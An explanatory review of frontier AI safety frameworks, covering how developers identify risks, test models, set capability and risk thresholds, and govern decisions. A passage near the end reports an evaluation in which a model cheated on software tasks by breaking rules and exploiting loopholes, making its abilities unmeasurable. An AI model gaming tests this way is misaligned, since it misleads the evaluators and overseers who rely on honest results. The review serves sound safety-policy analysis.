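# Tammy Masterson and Co-authors on How Frontier AI Safety Frameworks Structure Risk Management

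## What a frontier AI safety framework is and how the paper divides it

A frontier AI safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will manage severe risks from its most advanced systems. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models whose abilities equal or surpass those of the most advanced models available, so which models qualify changes as the field advances.

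"Severe risk" has no single agreed meaning. Alaga and colleagues define catastrophic risk as anything that could cause at least 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, and they concede that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most companies concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyber capabilities, and highly autonomous systems. A minority also cover unlawful discrimination at scale or child sexual exploitation. During 2025, several developers added sections on harmful manipulation and on misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

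In each framework, a developer specifies in advance a level of ability that would make a model dangerous (a capability threshold) and the measures (mitigations) that must be in place if a model reaches it. The developer then tests whether its models have reached that level. For example, under OpenAI's policy, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) excerpts at length, a model counts as "High" in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have suitable security controls while developing it and safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before deploying it. A model counts as "Critical" if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development as well,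 whether or not it plans a release.

This arrangement lets a developer put off costly measures until a model warrants them, and lets outsiders know beforehand what the developer should do. It can fail if a test misses an ability, the developer sets the threshold too high, or the promised measures turn out weaker than expected. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) addresses the last problem by making the "then" half measurable too. Under this framework, developers pair each capability threshold with a target for how well their mitigations must work, such as a limit on how often users defeat a model's safeguards.

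### From the Seoul commitments to the paper

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. The same year, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* listed nine processes for companies' safety policies. The first was "responsible capability scaling", a way of managing risk as a company makes its models more capable. The document divided it into seven practices, including risk assessment, thresholds specified in advance, and mitigations that a company commits to before it needs them.

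At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. The signatories also agreed to define thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate, and to explain what part outsiders play in assessing their models and their adherence to their frameworks.

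*Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson (2025), summarises what companies, governments and researchers then thought about how to write an effective framework. They wrote the 38-page paper at the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body now called the AI Security Institute, and submitted it on 5 February 2025, in the month of that deadline. They had few published examples to work from. At least twelve companies had published or announced frameworks by late 2025, but over half of those frameworks dated from that year, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

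The word "emerging" in the paper's title reflects this early stage. Buhl and colleagues use "emerging practice" to mean one that appears promising and is gaining recognition among experts but is not an agreed standard. This is a weaker requirement than "best practice", because a measure can qualify before anyone has shown that it reduces risk. Buhl and colleagues hope to take stock of what others have done so far and prompt new ideas, since the field is young and changing fast. Everything credited to them here comes from the paper's abstract and a summary of its introduction, not from the full text.

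### Three areas, and how others cut the same ground

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety framework into three core areas: risk identification and assessment, risk mitigation, and governance. The abstract does not list the advance decision on how much risk is acceptable as a separate area or place it within one of the three. Other writers use much the same division but disagree about where this decision belongs.

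| Source | Components | Place of the decision on acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Buhl and colleagues | Identification and assessment; mitigation; governance | Not named in the abstract |
| Alaga and colleagues | Identification; assessment; mitigation; governance | Mainly in identification |
| Campos and colleagues | Identification; analysis and evaluation; treatment; governance | At the start of analysis and evaluation |
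| Frontier Model Forum | Identification; thresholds; assessment; mitigation; governance | A component of its own |

Alaga and colleagues spread a developer's limits across three parts of their outline. Identification includes setting risk thresholds, assessment includes the criteria for deciding whether a model has a dangerous ability, and mitigation includes "red lines", the points at which a developer must pause. Campos and colleagues put the limits in one part, analysis. It begins with setting a risk tolerance, a level of risk that the developer commits not to exceed, from which they derive everything measurable. A 2005 review of risk management across industries found that setting the tolerance was part of the planning stage. Campos and colleagues moved it after identification because the right unit may depend on the kind of risk, such as economic damage for cyberattacks or casualties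 for biological weapons.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on the components of safety frameworks is the only one of these outlines to give thresholds their own heading. The Forum, an industry body, describes the list as a preliminary consensus among its member firms. The brief's summary table also puts defining thresholds under risk identification, so even this outline doesn't fully separate the two.

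The placement matters because a limit fixed before testing constrains what a developer may do with the results, whereas one settled while reading them can drift towards whatever the new model can do. A developer can also describe its tests and mitigations at length without ever stating a limit. Campos and colleagues found in early 2025 that no AI developer had explicitly set a risk tolerance of the kind they propose, and that companies defined one only implicitly, through the mitigations they chose.

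Otherwise the outlines agree closely. All of them cover identification, assessment, mitigation and governance, and they differ mostly in where one heading stops and the next begins. They are alike partly because they share sources. Alaga and colleagues point out that their four components also appear in older international standards, the Forum drew on the Seoul commitments and its members' own frameworks, and Buhl and colleagues set out to summarise existing thinking. The agreement is good evidence that people in the field describe risk management in the same terms, but weaker evidence that the shared outline is the right one, because the outlines did not arise independently.

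Governance, the last of the paper's areas, covers the people and procedures that keep a company to its own framework. Campos and colleagues describe it as "who does what" and "who verifies how it is done". In their model, a named senior manager owns each risk. A chief risk officer advises and challenges these managers but makes no risk decisions, and the board oversees them. Independent auditors check that the system works, and the company reports risks and incidents externally. They also include culture, because staff several levels below senior management often create or notice risks. The Frontier Model Forum also asks companies to include a procedure for updating the framework and to indicate how outsiders helped develop it. Company practice varies. According to *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer decides with the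 chief executive whether certain measures are sufficient, and shares plans with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governing body. OpenAI relies on an internal Safety Advisory Group, overseen by a committee of its board.

### What published frameworks contain

Companies' policies may not match an outline that experts agree on. METR checked twelve published policies for nine elements, most recently in December 2025. The right-hand column below is derived from METR's lists of which companies include each element.

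| Element | Policies with it | Policies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment mitigations (limits on what users can do with a model) | 12 | None |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| Updating the policy over time | 12 | None |
| Security of model weights (protection of the model from theft) | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Naver, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |
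| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Magic, Cohere, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Naver, Cohere, Amazon, xAI |
| Drawing out a model's full abilities during evaluations | 7 | Magic, Naver, Cohere, xAI, NVIDIA |

Six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) have all nine elements, while Cohere has four. By this count, every company includes some form of governance, one of the paper's three areas. Assessment is less consistent. Five of the twelve policies do not commit to testing models in a way that avoids underestimating them, and without that commitment a company could stay below its own threshold by testing badly. Three policies have no capability thresholds, so they lack the usual form of the conditional logic described above. Two of those three belong to Cohere and NVIDIA, which, as METR notes, emphasise domain-specific risks and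 do not focus solely on catastrophe.

The count records whether an element is present, not how strong it is. Under accountability, for example, METR includes "intentions to implement" oversight, which is weaker than having oversight in operation. The figures also go out of date quickly, because companies revise their frameworks. METR counted version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic has since replaced. Companies began publishing frameworks voluntarily, but California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one.

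### Frameworks beside older standards

In an October 2025 research memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ziosi and colleagues compared the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk management standards. The main standards were ISO 31000, which applies to any organisation, and ISO/IEC 23894, which adapts it to AI. The memo's 23 authors include Ben Bucknall and Siméon Campos, so it is not wholly independent of the work discussed above.

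Developers use "evaluations" to mean tests of a model. In the standards, risk evaluation is a later step, in which an organisation compares its estimate of a risk with criteria it has already set and decides whether the risk is tolerable. A company can therefore run many evaluations without doing a risk evaluation in this older sense.

Ziosi and colleagues found that the five companies tend to leave this step, and much of the reasoning behind it, implicit. The standards prescribe a procedure for finding risks, whereas the frameworks mostly start from a fixed list. The frameworks also rarely explain how to get from a test result to the estimate of likelihood and severity that the standards call for. Most of the five leave unclear, or do not address, what resources the people responsible for risk will have, although the standards treat adequate resources as a minimum. The authors acknowledge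 at several points that a company can do this work without publishing it, so the gaps may be smaller in practice than on paper.

A later paper, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), puts the criticism more strongly, saying that emerging safety practices are often misaligned with established risk management and may even undermine it. This matters for the paper by Buhl and colleagues, which identifies emerging practices by whether experts recognise them. Specialists in frontier AI may favour a practice that risk managers in aviation or medicine would question.

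The standards also have gaps. They were not written with general-purpose models in mind, and standards bodies revise them only every few years. Ziosi and colleagues credit the frameworks with several features that general standards rarely or never include. Microsoft, for instance, first looks for early signs of a dangerous ability and runs a deeper assessment only if it finds them. Some companies have channels for reporting serious incidents, and OpenAI provides for outside parties to stress-test its safeguards. The memo recommends that future standards for frontier AI include such features, and that developers justify their thresholds and tie them explicitly to the likelihood and severity of harm.

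## Identifying and assessing severe risks

Buhl and colleagues make risk identification and assessment the first of their three areas. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) cites their paper and METR's comparison to report that companies' frameworks mention workshops and exercises with experts, internal discussions, and expert forecasts. Mylius objects that these methods are unstructured and that no developer describes a systematic way of finding hazards.

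To identify and assess severe risks, a developer chooses risk domains, describes how harm could come about in each, works out what abilities a model would need to cause it, and tests for them. Each step builds on the one before, so careful testing cannot make up for a danger that everyone missed at the start.

### Choosing risk domains

The first step starts from preliminary research and consultation with experts, and produces a short list of domains. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists four features that make a risk suitable for a safety framework:

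- The model adds to the danger, beyond what existing tools such as search engines already offer.
- The harm would be severe and large in scale.
- There is a credible path to the harm, even if it is unlikely.
- The harm could be instantaneous or irreversible, which leaves little time to react.

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons fit this description well, because AI could give people with limited resources abilities that only a few well-resourced groups had before. Cyber attacks fit because one campaign could disrupt several essential services at once. The case for including autonomous behaviour is more speculative. The Forum includes it because an AI system might pursue aims that conflict with human intentions, or automate AI research too quickly for oversight to keep up, but it concedes that these risks have no historical precedent.

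The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the domains in twelve companies' frameworks, which gives these counts:

| Domain | Frameworks that name it | Which companies |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical or biological weapons | 11 | All but Cohere |
| Cyber attack or malware | 11 | All but Naver |
| Autonomy, loss of control or automated AI research | 9 | All but Meta, NVIDIA and Cohere |
| Manipulation or persuasion | 3 | Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, G42 |
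| Unlawful discrimination | 2 | NVIDIA, Cohere |
| Child sexual exploitation | 1 | Cohere |

Only six of the eleven companies in the first row also name radiological and nuclear weapons. Cohere rejects these, along with autonomy, arguing that studies of their likelihood lack mature methods and often lack clear threat models.

Most companies give no such reasons, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a comparison by SaferAI, the research organisation where Campos works. OpenAI and Meta do publish criteria for including a risk, but don't explain why the domains they left out don't meet them. One criterion is that the risk be measurable. This is practical, because developers can't test for a risk they have no way to measure, but it favours risks that people already know how to test for.

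### From threat model to dangerous capability

In the second step, developers build threat models for a domain, using a method adapted from cybersecurity and national security. Analysts can start from a catastrophe, such as a cyber attack that sets off a financial crash, and ask how AI might help cause it, or start from an AI model's capabilities and ask how someone might misuse them. The Frontier Model Forum recommends doing both. Analysts then fill in the details with forecasting studies, expert surveys, tabletop exercises that simulate an attack, and the history of comparable technologies. The finished scenario specifies who acts, which tasks they must complete, which of the model's capabilities they exploit, and what other tools they need.

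In a worked example from Meta's framework, the outcome to prevent is the fully automated compromise of a large company's network, even though the company has installed every security update and follows best practice. In the scenario, an attacker uses a model to break in, find sensitive data, gain higher access rights, move between machines and steal the data, for much less than such a service costs on the black market. The ability that would enable this is reliably solving complex "capture the flag" challenges (hacking exercises with a hidden target) at a professional level. A developer can test that ability, but the test alone doesn't show whether the model could complete the whole attack against a defended network.

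SaferAI found concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways only in the frameworks of Meta and xAI. xAI's framework sets out five steps in the design of a biological or chemical weapon. No company publishes probability or severity scores for its scenarios. But companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promise, under Measure 3.3, to model systemic risks with methods that are at least state of the art (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification*, 2025).

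In the third step, the developer turns each scenario into a capability to watch for. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) defines the relevant level as the point where access to the model would significantly increase someone's ability to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. For biology, developers have largely settled on "non-expert uplift". According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a model reaches this point when its specialised knowledge, troubleshooting or instructions meaningfully reduce the expertise, money or time a low-skilled person would need to create a biological threat. The next section covers how developers decide what counts as a meaningful reduction.

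The frameworks use capability as a proxy for risk because risk is hard to estimate. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes fully modeling every risk scenario as extremely difficult, and recommends starting with a limited set. Capability is an incomplete proxy because the danger from a given ability also depends on circumstances outside the model, such as how skilled attackers are and how cheaply they can extract a model's knowledge. In SaferAI's comparison, ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for tracking changes in these circumstances.

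### Testing: elicitation, timing and buffers

In the last step, the developer tests a model for a capability to get a result it can compare with its threshold. Companies use different kinds of tests. METR notes that xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Magic uses its benchmarks as a first screen and runs dangerous capability evaluations only if a model passes a set score.

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Testers use elicitation to rule out the second explanation. They may fine-tune the model (train it further on the task), give it tools, or connect it to software that lets it work through many steps. They need to try at least as hard as a realistic attacker would. The method in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* depends on sufficient elicitation, because without it evaluations can't show when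 a model reaches a threshold. SaferAI's comparison rated how well companies justify their elicitation methods. OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75% each, and five companies scored zero.

The timing of tests matters because a model can gain abilities during further training and after release, as users find better tools and methods. Frameworks differ on how often to test, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The first version of Anthropic's policy required an evaluation each time the computing power used in training grew fourfold, and version 2.2 set fixed time intervals as well. Naver tests every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold. Microsoft re-evaluates its models at least every six months to account for new fine-tuning methods and tools.

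Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on this point because they don't commit to a regular testing schedule. But METR counts nine policies that include some provision on timing, so at least four companies seem to mention when they will test without saying how often.

A safety buffer allows for growth in a model's abilities between tests. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at solving 60% of a set of tasks. A model that solves 55% is below the threshold today but could cross it before the next test. If the developer acts at 40% instead, it has a buffer of 20 percentage points. The buffer also allows for tests that fail to elicit a model's full abilities. Google DeepMind builds one in through "early warning evaluations", each with an alert threshold. The right size depends on how fast abilities grow between tests and how much the testers may have missed, neither of which a developer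 knows in advance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists buffers among the ways frameworks differ.

### How twelve frameworks score

SaferAI took its 65 criteria from the risk management framework by Campos and colleagues, which draws on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Its researchers scored each safety framework on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard), weighted the criteria by importance, and gave four areas equal weight in the total. They read only the safety frameworks, not test reports or other research, and gave lower scores for phrases such as "we may consider".

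| Area | Median | Highest score | Score from combining every company's best practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The last column shows that a company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The remaining 46 points are for standards that no company has met on paper. SaferAI describes its criteria as aspirational and says low scores may be natural in so young a field, which makes this gap less damning.

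The scores also depend on what SaferAI chose to count. Meta received 21%, slightly more than Google DeepMind, but another rating project, AI Lab Watch, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. SaferAI attributes the difference to its focus on explicit commitments. It also discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which ranked third. A company can score highly by promising a process, whether or not the process works or the company follows it.

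Some of the lowest scores are for identifying risks that nobody has yet listed. Campos and colleagues want developers to look for these through open-ended red-teaming, in which testers probe a model without deciding in advance what to look for. All twelve companies scored between 0% and 10% on this. Amazon and G42 mention that red-teaming may reveal new risks, and NVIDIA says it may test for "emerging risks", but none describes a process for discovering new categories of risk.

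Scores were slightly better on a separate criterion, identifying new risks after release. Meta and Cohere scored 50%, Meta for its periodic workshops and threat modelling exercises, but nine companies again scored 10% or less. Some developers also study how people use their released models, according to the Frontier Model Forum, so developers may be doing more than their frameworks commit them to. Even so, an outsider reading the frameworks has little reason to expect a developer to notice a danger outside its chosen domains.

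### Can anyone measure catastrophic risk well enough?

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, argues that there is a more basic problem than missing commitments. She treats a safety framework as a measuring instrument. Developers can't observe catastrophic risk directly, so they infer it from evidence such as test scores and red-teaming results, then assign the model to a safety level. Such an instrument needs validity, meaning the level reflects the real risk, and reliability, meaning different evaluators would reach the same level. Kasirzadeh doubts that frameworks have either. Her main example is the first version of Anthropic's policy, in which the company described these evaluations as "fundamentally difficult".

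Her first argument against validity is that the policy counted only devastation directly caused by an AI model as a catastrophe. This leaves out indirect harm, such as through an arms race between states, and harm from several models that are each safe alone. Red-teaming is another weakness because its success depends on the skill and imagination of the testers, who cannot try every input and may use a model quite differently from the public. Finding no problems is therefore weak evidence of safety, and a developer that wrongly places a model at a low level will release it with too little protection.

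Anthropic has since replaced that policy, but the scientific difficulty remains. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* described a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" in February 2026.

The best reply is that a developer can act sensibly without measuring the risk precisely, provided it has a rule to strengthen safeguards when results are inconclusive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers did this in 2025, applying stronger safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that further testing would show a model to be over a threshold.

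Kasirzadeh's own proposals are similar. Until better tests exist, she would consider larger buffers, a burden of proof on the developer, and staged release for models at the higher safety levels. The reply works well for reliability but less well for validity, because a rule about inconclusive tests cannot help with a harm that no test addresses.

A result from June 2026 shows how hard the reliability problem can be. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the suite has over 100 tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, and that METR uses them to calculate a "50% time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR detected cheating, such as breaking a task's rules or exploiting a loophole, more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other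 public model it had tested with the same agent software.

The time horizon then depended on how METR scored the cheating. R&D World gives the three values:

- If cheating counts as failure, which is METR's standard rule, the time horizon is about 11.3 hours.
- If METR discards those attempts, it is 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, because the data for several long tasks disappear.
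- If cheating counts as success, it is over 270 hours, far beyond the range in which the suite is reliable.

METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement. The highest value is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model, the tasks and the evaluator were the same. No buffer of ordinary size would cover a difference that large. The result supports Kasirzadeh on reliability, but the suite covers software tasks, so the result is more relevant to autonomy than to weapons.

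It also shows what the precautionary reply requires. METR's standard rule produces the lowest estimate of the model's ability, so a developer that relied on it alone would be resolving the doubt in its own favour. To be cautious, the developer would have to assume that the model might be as capable as the higher estimates suggest. That is workable for one model, but if such results become normal, a developer that takes this approach will end up applying its strongest safeguards to every new model, and the tests will no longer help it decide which models need them.

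One option is to rely less on any single score. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers incidents inside the developer, whether the developer's AI agents could do serious harm without anyone catching them, and how much automation is speeding up its research. The developer holds most of this evidence, so outside evaluators depend on it for access. For the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what METR published.

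## Deciding in advance how much risk is acceptable

To decide whether to release a model, a developer needs a reliable test score and a limit to compare it with, and someone has to choose that limit. The abstract of the paper by Buhl and colleagues does not mention thresholds. But two of its three authors, Buhl and Masterson, also worked with Hilton on a post for the AI Security Institute about applying frameworks to particular systems, *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* According to the post, a framework typically sets conditions for safe development and deployment, based on what a system can do and which safety measures are in place.

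The post recommends using a safety case to check whether a system meets those conditions. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough in a particular setting. It has to start from a precise claim about what "safe" means, and the post lists how to specify that claim as an open problem. One way to specify it is to state a limit on risk.

The Seoul commitments require companies to set thresholds but don't specify which type. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) write in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies may define them by model capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors.

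### Why the limit comes before the test

A company that has spent heavily on a model has strong incentives to conclude that its risks are acceptable. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a limit in advance prevents this motivated reasoning, because the company commits to a number before it knows whether doing so will stop it from releasing a model.

Developers also have a practical reason to set thresholds in advance. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) says that safeguards against weapons and cyber risks may take a lot of time and resources to prepare. A developer that starts only after a worrying test result may have nothing ready. The Forum adds that without advance thresholds, decisions about safety measures may become ad hoc.

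A company that can't change the limit can still argue that its model's risk falls below it, and Koessler and colleagues concede that risk thresholds may encourage artificially low estimates. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies bring in outside assessors and split each risk into steps. For a biological attack, different people would estimate how much a model helps with coming up with the idea, acquiring the agent, making more of it, formulating it and releasing it. An assessor who sees only one step would find it harder to skew the overall estimate.

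### Four kinds of threshold

Koessler and colleagues compare thresholds based on compute, capability and risk. The Frontier Model Forum adds a newer kind, based on outcomes.

| Kind | What the developer sets a limit on | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | The computing power used to train a model | Easy to measure, and to forecast before training | Can miss small dangerous models and catch large harmless ones |
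| Capability threshold | What a model can do | Testable, and closer to harm than compute | Leaves out circumstances such as the number of attackers |
| Outcome-based threshold | Harmful outcomes, with scenarios in which a model could uniquely enable them | Stays relevant as models change | Depends on choosing the right scenarios |
| Risk threshold | The likelihood and severity of harm | Concerns the harm itself | Needs risk estimates, which are unreliable |

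Compute thresholds work best as a first filter. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations), and places extra duties on its provider. Neither source supports using compute alone to decide whether a model is safe to release, because with better algorithms, developers can train a dangerous model using less compute.

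Meta uses outcome-based thresholds, such as its scenario of a fully automated attack on a company's network. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Meta withholds the details of how someone could carry out each scenario, for security reasons. That is sensible, but it makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the scenarios cover the main routes to the outcome.

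Capability thresholds are the most common kind in safety frameworks, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

### The case for risk thresholds and the case for capability thresholds

In some industries, regulators state acceptable risk as a number. Koessler and colleagues cite US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

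Their main argument for such limits in AI is that the limits directly concern harm to society. A developer might set a capability threshold on an ability that turns out to be harmless, but can't make that mistake with a risk threshold if the risk estimate is right. Risk thresholds also let a developer measure biological and cyber risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths. Without a common unit, the developer may unknowingly accept far more risk in one domain than in another. Because a risk threshold doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, companies can also adopt better ones as they appear.

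Risk estimates are hard to produce. AI has caused few incidents from which to calculate a probability, and researchers don't understand well why models fail. Companies know what their models can do, while governments have intelligence about attackers and weak points in society, so neither has all the relevant information. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They would let a risk threshold inform a decision without determining it. For instance, a company whose estimate exceeded the threshold could be required to notify its board or regulator, or to run further tests.

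The Frontier Model Forum calls capability thresholds an "effective compromise" because capabilities are more closely tied to harm than compute is and are easier to measure than risk. It accepts that these thresholds may not account for how people will use a system after release, and that risk thresholds could guide decisions more directly once reliable methods exist.

Under both positions, developers would act on capability thresholds for now. The disagreement is over whether a company should also state the risk limit on which those thresholds are based. Koessler and colleagues, who say it should, have the better argument, because nobody can tell whether a company's capability threshold is too high if the company never says how much risk it accepts. The Forum's preference is also convenient for its member firms, which can adopt capability thresholds without saying how many deaths or how much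 financial damage they would tolerate.

### A worked example

In an invented example, the chance of a very costly cyber attack is 4% a year, and a developer accepts a rise of at most 1 percentage point. Without safeguards, its new model would raise the chance to 7%, an increase of 3 points, which is three times the limit.

| Safeguards | Risk the model adds | Yearly chance of an attack | Within the limit? |
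|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 points | 7% | No |
| Remove half of the added risk | 1.5 points | 5.5% | No |
| Remove two thirds of the added risk | 1 point | 5% | Yes, just |

If a model adds *a* points of risk without safeguards and the limit is *t* points, the safeguards must remove at least 1 − *t*/*a* of the added risk. Here that is 1 − 1/3, or two thirds. A more capable model that added 5 points would need safeguards that remove four fifths. Safeguards that were good enough for one model may therefore be too weak for the next, even if the limit stays the same.

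The limit is only as clear as its terms, and Koessler and colleagues identify several that a developer has to settle.

- **Absolute or relative increase.** They recommend stating the rise in absolute terms, as this example does. A rise from 4% to 5% is a relative increase of 25%. If the developer had written "25%" into its framework and the starting chance were 20%, the same rule would allow a rise of 5 points.
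- **The baseline.** It may or may not include the risk from AI systems already in use. If each new model's baseline includes the models before it, five releases could each add 1 point and take the yearly chance from 4% to 9% without ever breaking the limit.
- **The scenarios in scope.** Separate 1-point limits for attacks on banks, hospitals and power grids could together allow about 3 points. US regulators faced this problem with rocket launches, where they once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast. They replaced these with one combined limit of 100 in a million.
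- **The period.** A yearly limit suits cyber attacks, but it could leave out a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

### Turning the limit into a capability threshold

The developer in the example can't measure "1 percentage point" by testing its AI model. It needs a threat model, which Koessler and colleagues call a risk model, to connect the AI model's abilities to the harm. They describe three steps: define the risk threshold, build the risk model, and find the abilities at which risk would exceed the threshold.

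Suppose, again with invented figures, that the developer's analysts use a set of professional-level hacking exercises. They estimate that a model completing 30% of them would add 1 point to the yearly chance of an attack, and one completing 60% would add 3. The developer sets its capability threshold at 30% and promises in its framework not to release a model that reaches it unless safeguards remove at least two thirds of the added risk. This rule works for models that score up to 60%. Above that, the developer needs a second threshold with stronger safeguards.

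The developer can now test against its limit, but the published rule no longer shows how much risk the developer accepts. A reader who sees "30% of the exercises" cannot derive the 1 point from it, or tell whether the developer accepts the same risk in a threshold for biological weapons.

The translation also fixes the analysts' assumptions about the world at the time it is made. If the number of skilled attackers later doubles, a model that scores 30% might add 2 points instead of 1 but still only just reach the threshold. If companies improve their defences, the threshold may become stricter than the developer intended. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, without considering how likely that harm was. They warn that this can make thresholds too restrictive.

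The AI Security Institute and the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, held a discussion at the AI Action Summit with people from AI companies, the nuclear and aviation industries, and research groups. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* records that several participants also found it hard to translate between risk and capability thresholds. Uncertainty about risk modelling has led developers to set thresholds in quite different ways.

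### How companies word their thresholds

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies define risk tiers and thresholds differently. Even the word "level" varies in meaning. In the March 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, an AI Safety Level Standard was a set of protective measures, and a separate capability threshold determined when the company had to apply it. In Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, Critical Capability Levels were levels of ability. A "level 2" at one company therefore can't be compared directly with a "level 2" at another.

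OpenAI's wording shows how a threshold can become more precise. Its December 2023 framework counted a model as "high" risk if it could enable "anyone with basic training in a relevant field" to create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat. The later version's test is whether a model gives a novice meaningful help beyond the tools of 2021. This fixed baseline stops the company from comparing each model only with the one before it, which avoids the gradual increase in the worked example. But "meaningful" still leaves room for judgement, and neither version gives a probability of harm.

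Google DeepMind's framework from February 2025 included a threshold for instrumental reasoning, the ability to work out steps towards a goal. A model reached the first level when its reasoning gave it "the potential to undermine human control", assuming no additional safeguards. How easily a model reaches that level depends on whether "potential" means any chance at all or a substantial chance.

Numerical thresholds alone don't solve the problem. xAI sets them for malicious use and loss of control, but the Future of Life Institute found that xAI doesn't tie them to specific threat scenarios or safeguards. A reader can therefore see whether a model passes, but not what passing means for the risk of harm.

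METR (2025) noted that there was no consensus on what counts as an acceptable level of risk, so a company that wants to state the risk it accepts has no agreed figure to adopt.

### The chance of missing a danger

Collman, Rogero and Brewer make a broader criticism in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. Their piece is part of a series published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but the views are their own. They reviewed five frameworks dated between December 2023 and March 2025, some of which the companies have since replaced.

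They argue that a developer should estimate the total risk it creates and stop if that risk exceeds the expected benefits. To do so, it would have to estimate the chances that it fails to anticipate a dangerous ability, that its tests miss one, and that it can't provide adequate safeguards, as well as the risk that remains after all safeguards (the residual risk). None of the five frameworks sets out a process for producing these estimates.

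The second of these matters most for thresholds. Collman and colleagues say that several frameworks treat a model's test result as the limit of its ability, and so assume that a model that tests below a threshold is below it, even though someone may later find a way to make the model do more.

Suppose the developer in the invented example applies its safeguards only when a test detects the dangerous ability, and the test misses it 20% of the time. Added risk is 1 point when the developer applies the safeguards and 3 points when the test misses the ability. The expected added risk is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 points, so the developer would exceed its 1-point limit even if it followed its framework exactly. To stay within the limit, it would need safeguards that remove five sixths of the added risk instead of two thirds. If the test missed the ability more than a third of the time, no safeguards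 that depend on the test could keep the developer within its limit.

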